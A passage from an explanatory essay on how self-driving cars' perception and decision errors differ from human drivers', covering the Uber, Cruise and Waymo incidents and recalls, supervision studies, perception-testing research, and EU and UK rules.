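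| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, though now partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The car had detected her in plenty of time, but it misclassified her, and this also made it predict her path wrongly. It never labelled her a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road.

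When the software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake needlessly. By then, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian. The crash therefore involved both a perceptual mistake and a bad rule for acting on what the car perceived, and the rule existed because the engineers knew that perception was unreliable.

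The person who was supposed to be supervising the car had been looking at her phone. The safety board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her less hard. This supports Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, who count the crash as a non-human error. A driver might not have recognized the pedestrian at once in the dark, but would have been very unlikely to keep switching between taking her for a vehicle and taking her for a bicycle, forgetting each time where she had just been.

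The other crash that changed the industry happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was designed to move out of traffic after one.

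Cruise's car detected the pedestrian before it hit her. It then misinterpreted the collision, lost track of where she was, and dragged her as it pulled over. Pulling over would have been sensible if its interpretation had been correct. A human driver might also have failed to avoid the first impact, but would be unlikely to drag her, because someone who has just hit a person would normally get out and look before moving the car.

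Both programmes ended. Teoh and colleagues describe the two crashes as enough to reduce public confidence and shut the programmes down. But the strangeness of the error was only part of Cruise's trouble. The company also failed to report the crash fully to the federal regulator. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits for driverless testing and for carrying passengers without a driver.

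### Seeing the bus and driving on

Many of Waymo's failures since 2025 were not failures to see. The best evidence comes from the software recall reports that the company must file with the regulator, in which it explains each defect.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. The software has a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the way.

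The rule had been in place for some time, but the cars began to misapply it only after an update in autumn 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Waymo traced 12 traffic citations to the defect, and no collisions. An outsider who had watched the cars wait correctly at school buses all summer would have wrongly expected them to keep doing so after the update. Amershi and colleagues described this danger for people who supervise software. Here, the people relying on the old behaviour were schoolchildren and their parents, who had no way of knowing it had changed.

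Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, 2025. But a year later the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

In a similar case on April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The error was in the decision to continue, although the car's estimate of the depth may also have been uncertain. People make this mistake too, often fatally, so requiring that any errors be human-like would not have ruled it out.

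Waymo first responded by using weather information and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where fast roads were likely to flood. It did not yet have a final fix, but its engineers could predict the conditions in which the cars would go wrong well enough to keep them away, even if they couldn't tell which puddle would cause a mistake.

A third example is a collision described in Claims Journal. A Waymo followed a police officer's traffic directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. The car had perceived the signal correctly, but it probably stopped following the directions once it could no longer see the officer. A driver would remember that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating its software on November 6, 2026, before it filed the recall.

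An earlier recall involved an error in prediction rather than perception. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing at an odd angle. The software could detect the truck, but according to NHTSA, it might wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same truck.

Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same odd mistake about the same truck within minutes, but two cars running the same software easily can. This makes a driverless fleet's errors more dangerous, because the next car may misread whatever the first one did, but also easier to predict once one has happened. An engineer who knew about the first collision could have predicted the second without knowing how the network worked.

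### Closed lanes

The same thing happened on a larger scale with freeway construction. In April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

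NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the errors in May, and both may apply. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a perceptual mistake, or they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, which is a bad decision. Waymo addressed both by improving how the software recognises construction zones, giving those zones higher priority, and making the cars slow down if they might be in one. The cars returned to the freeways on June 25.

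The errors came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, when three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, a Waymo met a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it failed to recognise the traffic break or recognised it and tried to get past anyway.

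On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The department also noted that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed earlier incidents in May.

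Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that it had to halt freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 19, Waymo filed recalls for the closed lanes and for officers' signals, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

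| Case | What the car detected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | The woman, 5.6 seconds before impact | Misread her, then waited to brake |
| Cruise, 2023 | The pedestrian, until the impact | Misread the collision, then pulled over |
| Waymo, towed truck, 2023 | The truck | Predicted its movement wrongly |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | The bus | Wrongly decided it was in the way |
| Waymo, floodwater, 2026 | The water | Slowed down instead of stopping |
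| Waymo, ramps in Phoenix, 2026 | Not the closure | Drove past the signs |
| Waymo, closed lanes, May 2026 | Not always the closure | Missed it or put other hazards first |
| Waymo, officer's signals, 2026 | The officer, until something blocked the view | Apparently stopped obeying the signal |

In most of these cases the car had detected what mattered. More humanlike vision might have helped the Uber car keep track of the woman, and might help Waymo's cars recognise a row of cones. It would not have corrected the rule about blocking buses or the decision to drive through water.

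### Drivers who are supposed to be watching

People still supervise most automated driving, such as the driver-assistance systems that carmakers sell to the public, which engineers call Level 2. Waymo's cars are Level 4, so they need no supervision within the conditions they are designed for. Their safety record is therefore weak evidence of how safe Level 2 systems are. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

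Some failures are easy to notice but hard to predict. In February 2022, the regulator opened an investigation into Teslas that braked hard for no apparent reason. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about a group of roughly 416,000 cars. Drivers said the braking came without warning and at random. The Tesla's driver notices such an error at once and can press the accelerator. The driver behind has less chance to respond, because he sees a clear road and has no reason to expect the car in front to stop.

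When the car fails to detect an obstacle, the mistake is harder to notice, because at first the car keeps going just as it would if it were about to brake. By the time the driver can be sure it won't brake, he may have very little time left to react.

In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and others, 76 people supervised a car whose automation was very reliable but not perfect. At the end of the drive, the car approached an obstacle, a stationary car or a large bag, and did not react. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 percent, hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits to them and reminded them to watch the road, but neither measure prevented the crashes.

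Those 21 drivers were watching, and the obstacle was plain to see. But they did not expect the car to fail to stop for it, perhaps because the car had handled everything until then. This is strong evidence that predictability matters to people who supervise a moving car. It is also evidence against relying on general warnings to make failures predictable, since the drivers knew that the system had limits but did not realize they had just reached one.

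The same pattern appears on public roads. In a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that ended in April 2024, the regulator identified 211 crashes in which the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to. Investigators had enough data to examine 109 crashes in more detail, and in 59 of them the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. These figures don't show how often drivers took over in time, because such cases rarely lead to a crash report.

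Trained supervisors may do better. The IIHS study includes 41 crashes of Level 4 test cars with a person in the driver's seat and no remote operator. The test car struck the other road user or object in only 1 of them, compared with 11 of the 64 crashes of driverless Waymos. This difference is consistent with test drivers preventing some of the collisions their cars would have caused. But the numbers are small, the two groups include different companies' cars on different streets, and test drivers are paid to watch.

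### Do non-human errors cause most of the deaths?

Driverless cars have had too few fatal crashes to test Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's claim that non-human errors cause most deaths in automated driving. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crash of any Level 4 car in the federal reports from 2021 to 2024, and the 2018 Uber crash happened with a supervisor at the wheel.

Their other example, the Tesla that did not respond to a white truck against a bright sky, involved a driver-assistance system, and the driver didn't brake either. Before each death, the machine made an error that an attentive person would probably not have made, and the person supervising it was not paying attention. The claim is true of these cases if the machine's error is called the cause, but one could just as well blame the supervisor's inattention. The safety board gave the Uber operator's failure to watch the road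 as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors.

The Autopilot crashes are the best evidence for the claim. A car that drives into something an attentive person could have seen for five seconds has made a non-human error. But the regulator selected these crashes because they suggested a defect in the system or in how it kept drivers attentive, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all deaths such errors cause. Estimating that share would require listing fatal crashes with the automation engaged and judging whether an attentive driver would have avoided each one.

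### What other road users expect

People outside a driverless car seem to treat it much as they would any other car. In an experiment that Dirk Rothenbücher and others published in 2016, a driver hid inside a costume that looked like a car seat, so the car looked empty. The researchers watched 67 people meet it at a crossing and a traffic circle. The encounters went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crossing just as people were about to step out.

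Waymo's error at school buses has the same form. When a car stops for a school bus, children expect from their experience of drivers that it has detected the bus and will wait. If it then sets off, that expectation has misled them at the most dangerous moment, whereas a car that never slowed would at least have given them a warning. Early braking ordinarily makes it easier to tell what a car will do next, but in this case it makes the car harder to predict.

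Drivers behind a driverless car also have to anticipate what it will do. If Waymos often braked for reasons that people couldn't see, we would expect other drivers to rear-end them more often than they rear-end one another. The IIHS study found that in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit Waymos from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. The difference could be due to chance, since it is based on 13 crashes, but a much higher rate for Waymos is unlikely.

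Waymo's advantage is smaller in rear-end crashes than in most other kinds of crash. In its own figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent and now make up about half of its cars' injury crashes. Waymo's cars themselves, however, ran into the back of another vehicle only 0.04 times per million miles, 91 percent less often than people did.

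One reason may be that a car can do little to stop someone else from hitting it. Another may be that some drivers were surprised when the Waymo stopped. The figures can't separate the two explanations. If surprise plays a part, Waymo could reduce these crashes by braking earlier and more gently, without making its perception more like a person's.

### Low averages and particular mistakes

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence against the view that AI perception must fail in ways people expect in order to be safe. Its cars make errors that drivers find bizarre and that most people around them have had no chance to learn, yet the cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. This is partly because they avoid human errors. They don't get drunk or tired, and they can use lidar and radar to detect things that a person would miss in the dark.

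California's decision is defensible even though the 11 incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries and the company responsible reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than people have. That figure comes from surface streets, so the department could not rely on it for freeways. Construction workers standing behind cones also depend on drivers treating a closed lane as closed, and a car that enters at speed may kill one of them the first time something goes wrong. If a regulator waited for injuries to show up in the averages, workers would have to be hurt before it acted.

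Waymo's earlier attempt to correct the error also mattered. In June the company had reason to think it understood why its cars entered construction zones. When they did so again in October, it became clear that neither the company nor the department could say when the next incident would happen. That the people responsible couldn't predict the mistake mattered more here than how strange it was. Drivers also stray into closed lanes and pass school buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass them illegally before it decided on the recall. Unlike a careless driver's habits, though, a fault in Waymo's cars can be shared by thousands of them.

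According to Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers do, so if a city banned them because of an alarming mistake, there would be about three more such crashes for every million miles that went back to average human drivers. The increase might be smaller, since some passengers would switch to buses or to taxi drivers who are safer than average. The people hurt in those extra crashes would attract much less attention than a robotaxi driving between cones, because everyone already knows how human drivers cause accidents.

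California's order was narrower than that. It removed the cars from the roads where they kept making the same mistake but left them on city streets, where their record is good. The order will stay in force until Waymo gives the department evidence that it has corrected the problem. It does not require the cars' mistakes to be ones that people would make.

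## How engineers and lawmakers write the demand into rules

California's freeway order came after Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. To prevent such mistakes, engineers need requirements they can test before a car goes on the road. These are hard to write for vision because nobody can list every scene a car must interpret correctly. One answer is to use human eyesight as the standard.

### If a person can see it

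In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) start from the principle that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect a machine's. To make this testable, they measured how much change people can tolerate.

They used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to choose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered contrast. The same setting can affect two pictures differently, since brightening a dark photograph makes it clearer and brightening a bright one washes it out. The researchers therefore scored each altered image by how much visual quality it had lost:

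visual change = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an automatic estimate of image quality, and equals 1 if the altered image looks as good as the original. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, get a visual change score of 0.

About 2,000 people then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one showed a car. For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the pairs by amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. For frost, that point was a visual change of 0.84.

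A requirement called correctness-preservation says that a system must be at least as accurate on frosty images, up to the threshold of 0.84 in visual change, as it is on the originals. A second requirement, prediction-preservation, is that the system must keep giving the same answer, right or wrong, as often across the whole permitted range as it does when the change is very small. Engineers can check this second requirement on unlabelled images.

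The second requirement has its own threshold, the point at which people start to change their answers. The threshold for contrast was only 0.28, while people's accuracy didn't drop until 0.77. Presumably some people switched from wrong answers to right ones, which made up for those who did the opposite.

To check a model, a program draws 200 batches of 50 photographs, alters each photograph by a random amount within the permitted range, and estimates how far the model's accuracy drops. The model passes if

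drop + 1.645 × s ≤ 0

where s is the standard deviation of the estimate. The second term is a safety margin, which gives 95 percent confidence that there is no drop. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 99.53 to 99.08 percent, a drop of 0.45 points. With s at 0.61 points, the sum is about 1.45, so the network failed.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. The margin is so strict that, with the same s, ResNet-50 would have had to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which is impossible for a network that already gets 99.53 percent right. The size of the drops in accuracy is therefore more informative than the failures. No model lost more than about half a point on ImageNet photographs, but the losses on the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.8 to 8 points.

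The test also ranked some models differently than a standard benchmark did. One model came first of seven on compressed CIFAR-10 images in the benchmark but fifth on correctness-preservation. The benchmark consists mostly of mild changes, so it didn't show how badly the model did on stronger ones that people still tolerate.

These requirements only make machines succeed where people succeed. They don't apply beyond the human threshold, so a system may still recognise a car through frost that no human can see through. They also allow errors that people wouldn't make. Correctness-preservation compares average accuracy on original and altered photographs. In one of the paper's examples, a network recognises only one of three originals but passes because it does no worse on the altered ones. Engineers would therefore also need to set a minimum accuracy on clear images.

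The thresholds also apply only to recognising cars in one kind of image with one change at a time, while a winter road may combine frost, blur and poor light. On CIFAR-10 images, the frost threshold was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The thresholds may be too lenient for machines that replace drivers, because people saw each image so briefly and drivers can look for longer.

### Fast recognition and slower reasoning

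Two of the same researchers have proposed a design that would make it easier to show that a perception system is safe. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, borrow from a theory in psychology that people have two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Their system would classify an object in three steps:

1. A network removes the effects of lighting, viewing angle and similar conditions from the image.
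2. A second network quickly compares the result with typical examples of each class, and reports an answer and its confidence.
3. If the confidence is too low and there is time, a reasoning program considers other possible answers and tests them by asking yes-or-no questions about the image.

Suppose someone has covered a bicycle in flowers. The fast network may fail to recognise the rider as a cyclist, because few cyclists look like that. The reasoning program can check whether the image contains flowers, and infer from its stored knowledge that flowers don't stop someone from being a cyclist. Salay and Czarnecki argue that no amount of training on pictures would make the fast network perfect, because a cyclist is anyone riding a vehicle by their own effort, whatever they look like.

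Each part would be easier to check than a single large network. Engineers could test the first network thoroughly, since many systems could share it. Experts could judge whether the typical examples make sense. They could also read the reasoning program's knowledge and use formal logic to check it for contradictions.

Salay and Czarnecki sketched this design but did not build it. Its main weakness is that the reasoning starts only when the fast network is unsure. If the network confidently mistakes a lorry for the sky, the reasoning never starts. It is also too slow to help when a child runs into the road. The researchers say that handling unfamiliar inputs that need a fast response is a key unsolved problem.

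They also suggest using error consistency as evidence that a machine recognises objects as people do, but say they don't want to copy human weaknesses. A high κ would require some of those weaknesses, so their other recommendation, counting the machine's errors on scenes that people find easy, fits their purpose better.

### Safeguards for a machine that sees differently

Engineers can also leave the machine's vision as it is and limit the harm its mistakes do. One way is to make the car drive more cautiously when the network's classification is uncertain. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a person walking beside a bicycle. The network assigns probabilities of 0.55 to "cyclist", 0.40 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "car", so choosing the most likely label would be a mistake. Instead, the network can output the smallest set of labels whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95, which here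 is "cyclist" and "pedestrian". If the car does something that is safe for both, it will be safe at least 95 percent of the time.

This guarantee holds only if the network's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it rates at 0.55 are right 55 percent of the time. One error in twenty would also be far too many for a car. But raising the guarantee to 99 percent would put all three labels in the set, and there may be no action that is safe for all of them. The system may then have to abstain from answering and leave the decision to a person or to a cautious default such as slowing down.

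Calibrated confidence and abstention catch errors in scenes where the network is uncertain, including scenes that look clear to people, but they miss its confident errors. *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans* describes a test of four systems from Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Google on 1,208 new photographs of household objects. Across all labels, the systems averaged 46 percent confidence and 44 percent accuracy. But where they were at least 80 percent confident, they averaged 90 percent confidence and only 63 percent accuracy. People were overconfident too, with 94 percent confidence and 70 percent accuracy. The accuracy figures depend on judges' estimates of how many people would agree with a label, so a true but unhelpful label such as "indoor" may have counted against the machines. Even so, a system can be well calibrated on average and still be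 badly overconfident in the high-confidence judgments a car would rely on most.

Independent sensors can catch some confident errors. Salay and Czarnecki note that lidar may register exhaust fumes on a cold day as solid, while a camera shows what they are. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if the lidar also misses a tenth of the obstacles that the camera misses, both will miss one in 1,000. The system also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will brake for each sensor's false alarms. A second sensor doesn't help when the car detects a school bus correctly but wrongly decides to drive on.

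A runtime monitor is software that checks the perception system while it runs. In a design by Jha, Rushby and Shankar, which Salay and Czarnecki describe, the system predicts what its sensors will report next and treats a large difference as a warning. Such a monitor might detect that a lorry has vanished between two frames, or that labels keep changing, as they did before the Uber crash. It would miss a lorry that the system had never detected, because the system would both predict and report an empty road.

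Companies and regulators can also limit where a system operates, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from roads likely to flood. This prevents all the errors that the excluded conditions would have caused, including undiscovered ones, but it doesn't prevent unexpected errors on the remaining roads. The limit may also depend on the car detecting that conditions have changed, so a car that doesn't recognise fog will keep driving into it.

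Engineers bring such measures together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If they claim that a car detects pedestrians at night, for example, they have to include the tests that support this. A reviewer can then spot a claim without evidence before anyone has seen the car fail. But the safety case will not cover a hazard that neither the engineers nor the reviewer thought of.

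In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for engineers from a University of York programme, Ward recommends interpretability as one way to find a model's weaknesses and predict its behaviour. Ward adds that some projects mainly need to explain accidents afterwards, while others can't accept any accidents and so need prediction more. Developers would still have to pass these predictions on to drivers and pedestrians.

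### Showing people what the machine sees

A car can give its driver some of this knowledge by displaying the objects it has detected. The display lets drivers notice an error if they compare the screen with the road at the right moment, but it doesn't let them predict errors.

A display could also show how confident the car is. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this idea in a task unrelated to driving. With an AI's help, 72 people judged from details such as age and occupation whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Some of them saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. This helped them trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, even if they had to decide whether to rely on it before seeing its answer, but it did not improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues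 suggest that improvement may also depend on whether people know things that the AI doesn't. In a second experiment, explaining individual answers did not noticeably help people judge when to trust the AI.

Drivers may benefit more from seeing the car's confidence, because they can often see what the car has misidentified. But a display can show confidence only in objects that the car has detected. If the car misses a lorry, the screen shows what looks like empty road in its place.

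A driver who recognises the problem must still take over in time. The drivers who crashed on Victor's test track were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to stop. A display that showed the obstacle might even have strengthened that expectation. Showing what the car is about to do, such as whether it will brake, would address this mistake more directly than showing what it has detected.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

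Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as identifying people by their faces from a distance, and safety components of some regulated products.

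Article 13 also requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect it. Another clause covers circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a company knows that its scanner software does badly on images from older machines, it has to tell the hospital. This disclosure requirement is the closest the Act comes to requiring predictable errors, but it does not forbid a company to sell a system that also fails in ways nobody can foresee.

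The duties on human oversight take such failures for granted. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, supervisors must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a system and to monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to:

- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act calls automation bias;
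- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override it;
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The duty to let supervisors understand a system's limitations may be an indirect demand for predictability, since nobody can understand limitations that follow no pattern. But the article applies these duties only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a supervisor might satisfy this one by knowing how often the system errs and checking its output carefully. Even a simple pattern may be hard to pass on, since most of the Stall Catchers players did not notice that nine of their assistant's ten errors were of one kind.

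When AI is used to identify people from a distance, the Act also bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. This check is most useful if people don't make the same mistakes as the machine. In Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' study, human judges repeated very few of the networks' false matches, which gives the check some support.

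None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the same law, the duties will not apply directly to machinery, such as factory robots. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. Similarly, the Act has always left cars to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

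Companies that follow official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the EU's AI law. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The remaining standards might specify how well a supervisor must understand a system's mistakes, which the law does not.

### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

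Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers cars that drive with nobody monitoring them, so it can't rely on a supervisor as the EU's rules do. Under the Act, a car drives safely if it "travels to an acceptably safe standard". The transport secretary must write principles for judging this. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires these principles to aim for cars whose safety is "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers".

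The government's draft, published in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), calls for safety "equivalent" to that of a careful and competent driver. The government chose "equivalent" over "higher" partly because nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. It also argues that a careful and competent driver is already safer than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. A draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same standard and also requires manufacturers to present a safety case.

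The British principles have no legal force yet. They take effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve them. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the government plans to put them before Parliament in 2027, depending on the outcome of a consultation that ran until September.

One of the ten draft principles is that "self-driving vehicles should behave in a predictable manner". According to its explanation, other road users should be able to understand how the car moves and signals, but they need not be able to predict what it will fail to see. A car could meet this principle on almost every journey and still have a rare blind spot that nobody knows about. Another principle requires the car to recognise its own limits and respond when it may exceed them, so the car and its makers must foresee failures. The government considered a principle on explainability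 but left it to other parts of the rules.

The draft does not require human-like errors. The government accepts that a car's driving "may look and feel different to a human" and may bring different risks. But some non-human errors would still fall short of the standard of a careful driver. Regulators would assess how a car behaves because the government expects to have too little British driving data to set a numerical crash target in the near future. A car that drives between the cones of a closed lane has not behaved like a careful and competent driver, even if its fleet has had few crashes.

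The draft doesn't say how many such lapses a car may have before it fails, or whether quicker reactions elsewhere can make up for them. The Act compares levels of safety, which suggests that they can. A further principle limits this trade-off by saying that regulators should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A fleet that protected most people but repeatedly endangered cyclists could fail under that principle, whether or not a human driver would have made the same mistakes.
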